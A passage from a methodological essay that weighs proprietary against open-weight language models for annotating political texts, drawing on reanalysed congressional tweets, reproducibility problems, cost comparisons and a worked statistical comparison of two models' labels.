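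The choice of model can even reverse a conclusion. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera reanalysed about 2,900 tweets by members of the US Congress that people had labelled as civil or uncivil. With the human labels, a regression that also included chamber and gender gave a negative coefficient for Republicans, meaning that their tweets were less often uncivil than Democrats'. When they instead used labels from ten set-ups of text-generating models, including GPT-5.5, Gemma, Llama and Mistral, all ten gave a positive coefficient, eight of them statistically significant. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller open model that they had trained on hand-labelled tweets, came close to the human result.

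Choosing an open-weight model would not have prevented the error, since Gemma, Llama and Mistral also got the sign wrong, as GPT-5.5 did. Checking one chatbot against another would not have helped either. The five best set-ups all mislabelled the same 298 tweets, and RoBERTa got 182 of those right. A researcher who saw five models agree might reasonably have taken her finding to be robust.

Economists have met the same problem. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* compares three leading models' scores of how exposed different jobs are to AI. The average score differed 3.6-fold between models, and one county-level estimate was negative and statistically significant with one model's scores but positive and insignificant with another's.

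The best remedy so far is design-based supervised learning, in which people label a random sample and the researcher uses those labels to correct the regression. On the congressional tweets, it brought every set-up's estimate to within about 0.02 of the human benchmark. It works with both open and closed models because it needs nothing from a model except its labels. But it makes the estimates less precise. With a tenth of the tweets labelled by hand, the 95% confidence interval was 0.46 wide using the worst model's labels and 0.30 using the best's, against 0.25 using the hand-labelled tweets alone. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera reduced the width to about 0.25 by combining Gemma, Llama and Mistral. On this dataset, then, the researcher could have learned as much by analysing only the hand-labelled tweets.

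## Which reasons for using a proprietary model hold up

If authors must justify using a proprietary model, reviewers need a way to tell good reasons from bad ones. Michaelov and colleagues make the fullest attempt at a standard, which is whether a study using a closed model can answer the researcher's question. They conclude that for most research about language models it can't, with a few exceptions. They don't cover annotation directly, so applying their standard to it takes an extra step.

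### Three problems with closed models

Companies change and retire their models, so a result from one run may not hold for the next. Michaelov and colleagues call this the versioning problem.

The credit assignment problem arises because researchers see how a whole product behaves and can't tell how much of that behaviour comes from the language model. In one experiment that Michaelov and colleagues cite, a system with a calculator did better at arithmetic than its language model did alone. Someone who saw only the system's answers might have concluded the language model was good at arithmetic. Companies could avoid this by offering the language model without additions, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3.

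Closed models return little besides text, which is known as the information restriction problem. One test of whether a model's output fits the physical world uses a story about Marissa, who forgets her pillow on a camping trip and stuffs an old sweater with something instead. The researcher checks whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". With a closed model, the researcher would have to ask which word makes more sense. Asking also tests how well the model answers questions, which seems to favour larger models with more fine-tuning, the second stage of training.

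### Which research goals allow a closed model

How much these problems matter depends on the goal. This table gives the verdicts of Michaelov and colleagues, with an example question added for each goal.

| Goal | Example question | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Can any system do this task? | Yes | Yes |
| Generating solutions that people can verify | Is there a proof of this theorem? | Yes | Yes |
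| Model evaluation | How accurately does this model label speeches? | Only in principle, after mitigating versioning | Yes |
| Model comparison | Which of these models labels them better? | Only in principle, after mitigating versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Behavioural interpretability | What do the outputs reveal about why the model makes certain mistakes? | Only in principle, after mitigating all three problems | Yes |
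| Mechanistic interpretability | Which internal calculations produce the mistakes? | No | Sometimes, but the training data or code may be necessary |

Reasons that hold "only in principle" do not currently hold in practice, because Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that offers the necessary guarantees. An existence proof avoids the problems because a single success shows that the task is possible, whatever happens to the model afterwards.

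Palmer, Smith and Spirling's verdict on comparing models is stricter than their own discussion, which accepts that researchers could compare closed models as complete products if the versions were stable and the researchers didn't try to explain why one did better. That is usually the comparison an applied researcher needs.

### Applying the standard to annotation

The political scientist with 50,000 speeches wants to learn about parliament and may not care how a language model behaves in general. But Michaelov and colleagues also supply a checklist, and its first question is whether any main result depends on a model's behaviour generalising. Authors who answer yes must then say whether readers can get the identical system and whether they themselves know enough about it to support their claim.

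A researcher studying parliament has hand-made labels for 500 speeches, and she trusts a closed model to label the other 49,500 because it did well on those 500. Her result therefore depends on a model evaluation, which a closed model can support only if she deals with versioning.

She can do part of this herself by drawing the 500 speeches at random, keeping them out of her work on the prompt, and sending them to the model mixed in with the rest. Any change in the model during the run should then affect both sets alike. Her accuracy estimate will hold for the labels she used, even if the company later replaces the model. She loses this protection if she tests the model in March and labels the other speeches in May.

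A researcher who labels parliamentary speeches with a proprietary model can publish the labels so that others can rerun her regression. But they can't regenerate the labels once the company retires the model, and a colleague who wants to add the next parliament's speeches will need a different model. A closed model is therefore easier to defend for a single finished study than for a dataset that researchers plan to extend every year.

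Credit assignment is less of a worry here because the researcher doesn't need to know whether a wrong label came from the model or from a filter, as long as she knows how often the labels are wrong and on which kinds of speech. Information restriction matters if she wants to send borderline speeches to human coders. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, describe a proposal to use models' confidence scores to choose which items people can safely leave to the models. Asking a closed model to rate its confidence would be a poor substitute, because its answer may not match its internal probabilities.

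Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, advise researchers to decide before they start how closely the model's labels should agree with the hand-made ones, based on what the later analysis requires. Using the hand-made labels to correct the regression, as in design-based supervised learning, also makes a researcher's finding depend less on which model she chose.

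### Better performance

The most obvious reason for using a closed model is better performance, but Michaelov and colleagues reply that reported performance alone is generally not a good reason to prefer one. The system may have changed since its score was published, and it may have had help that outsiders don't know about. Stoltz and colleagues distrust such scores for open models too, partly because test questions leak into training data. They cite evidence that a small Qwen model could complete the text of 223 questions from a well-known mathematics test.

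This is a good reply to someone who cites a leaderboard. It is much weaker against a researcher who has tried both open and closed models on the speeches she is studying, because her test covers the labels she will use. Better performance can justify a closed model if she has measured it on her own task.

A researcher shouldn't assume that the difference between proprietary and open-weight models will be large. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the open-weight model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures grow by a day every day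 until someone releases a better open-weight model, and Kimi's gap was only 64 days when its weights came out in November.

Other estimates are somewhat larger. On its own index, the research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Public tests may overstate how well open models perform compared with proprietary ones.

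A lag of three or four months is a weak reason for choosing a closed model, since many papers spend longer than that in peer review. If a closed model from last summer would have labelled the speeches well enough, the best open-weight model probably can now. But none of these indexes measures how well a model labels parliamentary speeches, and Stoltz and colleagues point out that larger or newer models don't do better at every task. For some tasks, a list of keywords may do better than a language model.

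### Cost and convenience

Most researchers cannot themselves run Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that is three months behind. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, as 송 (2026) reported on the Korean news site Wikitree. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters times the bits that store each one. Even at four bits each, which is heavy compression, Kimi would need about 1,400 gigabytes. Stoltz and colleagues say that machines in university computing clusters commonly have 128 to 512 gigabytes.

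Smaller models are much easier to run. Stoltz and colleagues estimate that a consumer graphics card costing around $300 can hold a model of 16 to 24 billion parameters at four bits per parameter. But Salgado, Kendall and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs in Qualitative Research* that even Qwen-8B takes about 8 gigabytes of memory to load and more to run, and that not every researcher has suitable hardware.

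She can rent an open-weight model instead. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives Moonshot's price as $2 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $10 per million of output. That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, but the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, another proprietary model. If each speech and its prompt come to 1,000 tokens and each answer to 100, labelling 50,000 speeches would cost about $150 with Kimi and $300 with Opus. Both are significant sums for a doctoral student, but saving money is clearly not a general reason to choose a closed model.

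Two public projects, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a similar one in Europe, also let researchers examine the internal workings of widely used open-weight models for free. Michaelov and colleagues mention these along with commercial hosts, which they say resolve the versioning problem. That seems too optimistic about the hosts, given how much labels varied when Higton, Tucker and Barrie sent manifesto sentences through a routing service. A researcher who rents should choose one host, record its settings and, if possible, keep a copy of the weights, since even Kimi's 1,400 gigabytes would fit on an ordinary external drive.

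Convenience is harder to dismiss, because setting up a model takes skill and time. But a hosted open-weight model requires about the same code as a proprietary one, so researchers who lack a graphics card or the skill to set up a model can usually rent access to an open-weight one. A proprietary model may still be justified if, for example, a university allows researchers to send confidential interviews only to a company with which it has a contract, and the models that fit on a researcher's laptop fail her accuracy test. If she reports both facts, a reviewer should accept them as justification.

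### Studying the product itself

A researcher may also want to study a closed model itself, for example to examine ChatGPT's answers about vaccines. Michaelov and colleagues think that research on how AI affects people and society should generally use the systems people actually use, although authors should say so explicitly. They compare such research to earlier work on gender bias in Google Translate. If a product might cause harm, even one documented case can matter because it proves that the harm is possible.

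The strongest reason for using a closed model is to study that product itself, but this reason supports only claims about the product. A researcher who finds that ChatGPT gives bad medical advice in June can report that with the date, but she can't conclude that language models in general give bad medical advice, or that ChatGPT still will in December.

She also has to test the version that people use. The chat page may add features such as a memory of earlier conversations, so sending questions through the API may test something rather different from what a patient uses at home.

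The reason does not extend to annotation, because ChatGPT's popularity affects neither how hostile the speeches are nor whether the model labels them correctly.

### Output that people can check without the model

Michaelov and colleagues also accept closed models for producing one-off solutions that people can verify, such as mathematical proofs. Suppose two computer scientists ask a proprietary model for a faster way to find the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The model produces an algorithm and a proof that it works. The scientists check the proof, simplify it and publish it.

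If the company withdrew the model, the algorithm would be unaffected, because any competent reader can follow the proof without the model. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for such work, and requiring Khanna, Putterman and Song to use an open model would not have helped readers. A claim that Astra can solve a certain share of open problems would be different, because it would evaluate the model.

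The same reason applies to more routine uses, such as having a closed model write the script that downloads the political scientist's speeches, because the script will run without the model.

This reason applies fully to labels only if people review every label that enters the analysis. Anyone can check a single label by reading the speech, but checking all 50,000 would defeat the purpose of using a model, so the researcher checks a sample and relies on the model for the rest. Reviewing every label might be feasible in a study of 600 speeches, but Fang and colleagues note that annotating by hand can be cheaper for smaller projects.

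### Starting small, or adding an open baseline

Stoltz and colleagues make a milder proposal that doesn't require deciding in advance which reasons are good. They advise social scientists to start with small, open models, validate them on hand-labelled texts from their own collection, and move to a larger model only if the small one isn't good enough. They prefer small models because these use less energy and more people can rerun the work.

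This advice is useful because the researcher only has to ask whether an open model is adequate for her study. If it is, she can ignore a closed model's slightly higher score. The advice works best if she sets a target beforehand, since otherwise she can decide what counts as adequate after seeing the scores.

Under the other proposal, she could use the closed model but would also run an open one. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, examined 640 papers and found access or licensing problems in 35.9% of them, including reliance on commercial APIs. They recommend that every study of a proprietary model include at least one open baseline, so that something remains replicable if the company withdraws its model. Baltes and 21 colleagues make a similar recommendation and apply it to annotation. They allow authors to omit the baseline if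 it is impractical or the model is tangential to the study.

An open baseline takes little extra work and gives reviewers a comparison for judging a claim of better performance, but the main result is still just as hard to replicate. If both models lead to the same finding, it is fair to ask why the author didn't just report the open one. Agreement between the models also doesn't show that the finding is right. The hand-made labels are still a better check, because models can share errors, as they did on the congressional tweets.

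### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher tests one closed and one open-weight model on the same 500 hand-coded speeches. The closed model codes 420 correctly (84%) and the open one 410 (82%).

| | Open model right | Open model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model right | 390 | 30 |
| Closed model wrong | 20 | 60 |

Both models labelled the same speeches, so she should compare them speech by speech. They were both right or both wrong on 450 speeches, so those can't show which model is better. Of the other 50, the closed model got 30 right and the open model got 20.

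Difference = (30 − 20) / 500 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points

Standard error = √(30 + 20 − (30 − 20)² / 500) / 500 ≈ 0.0141

95% interval = 0.02 ± 1.96 × 0.0141, or about −0.8 to 4.8 points

McNemar's test, which Baltes and colleagues suggest for such comparisons, gives a p-value of about 0.16. The closed model may be nearly five points better or slightly worse. If neither kind of model were the default, she might reasonably pick the one with the higher score. Under the 2024 rule, she needs a reason to depart from the open model, and this difference in accuracy isn't one. She would need roughly 2,000 hand-coded speeches for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points if the models disagreed this often.

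Even if the closed model really is two points more accurate, that might not help her. Suppose half of the 500 speeches came shortly before an election, and 40 of the closed model's 80 errors were polite pre-election speeches that it labelled hostile. If its other errors cancelled out, it would overstate the share of pre-election speeches that are hostile by 16 points, and she could find a rise that isn't there. The open model's 90 errors, if they were spread evenly, would be more likely to make a real rise look smaller. She should check which speeches each model mislabels before choosing one.

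Now suppose the speeches are in Icelandic and the open models cope badly with it. The closed model gets 450 of the 500 right and the best open one 380. The closed model alone is right on 90 speeches and the open one alone on 20, so the difference is 14 points, with an interval of about 10 to 18. She could then write:

> We labelled the speeches with a proprietary model (version dated 1 October 2026) between 9 and 11 November 2026. On 500 randomly chosen speeches that we had not used to write the prompt, it matched our hand-made labels 90% of the time, above the 85% target we had set in advance. The best of three open-weight models matched them 76% of the time (difference 14 points, 95% interval 10 to 18). We used the hand-made labels to correct our regression for labelling errors. The open model's labels, corrected in the same way, gave an estimate with the same sign but a wider interval.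 We have published the prompts, all labels from both models and our code. Readers can reproduce the regression from these files but may be unable to regenerate the proprietary labels once the company retires the model.
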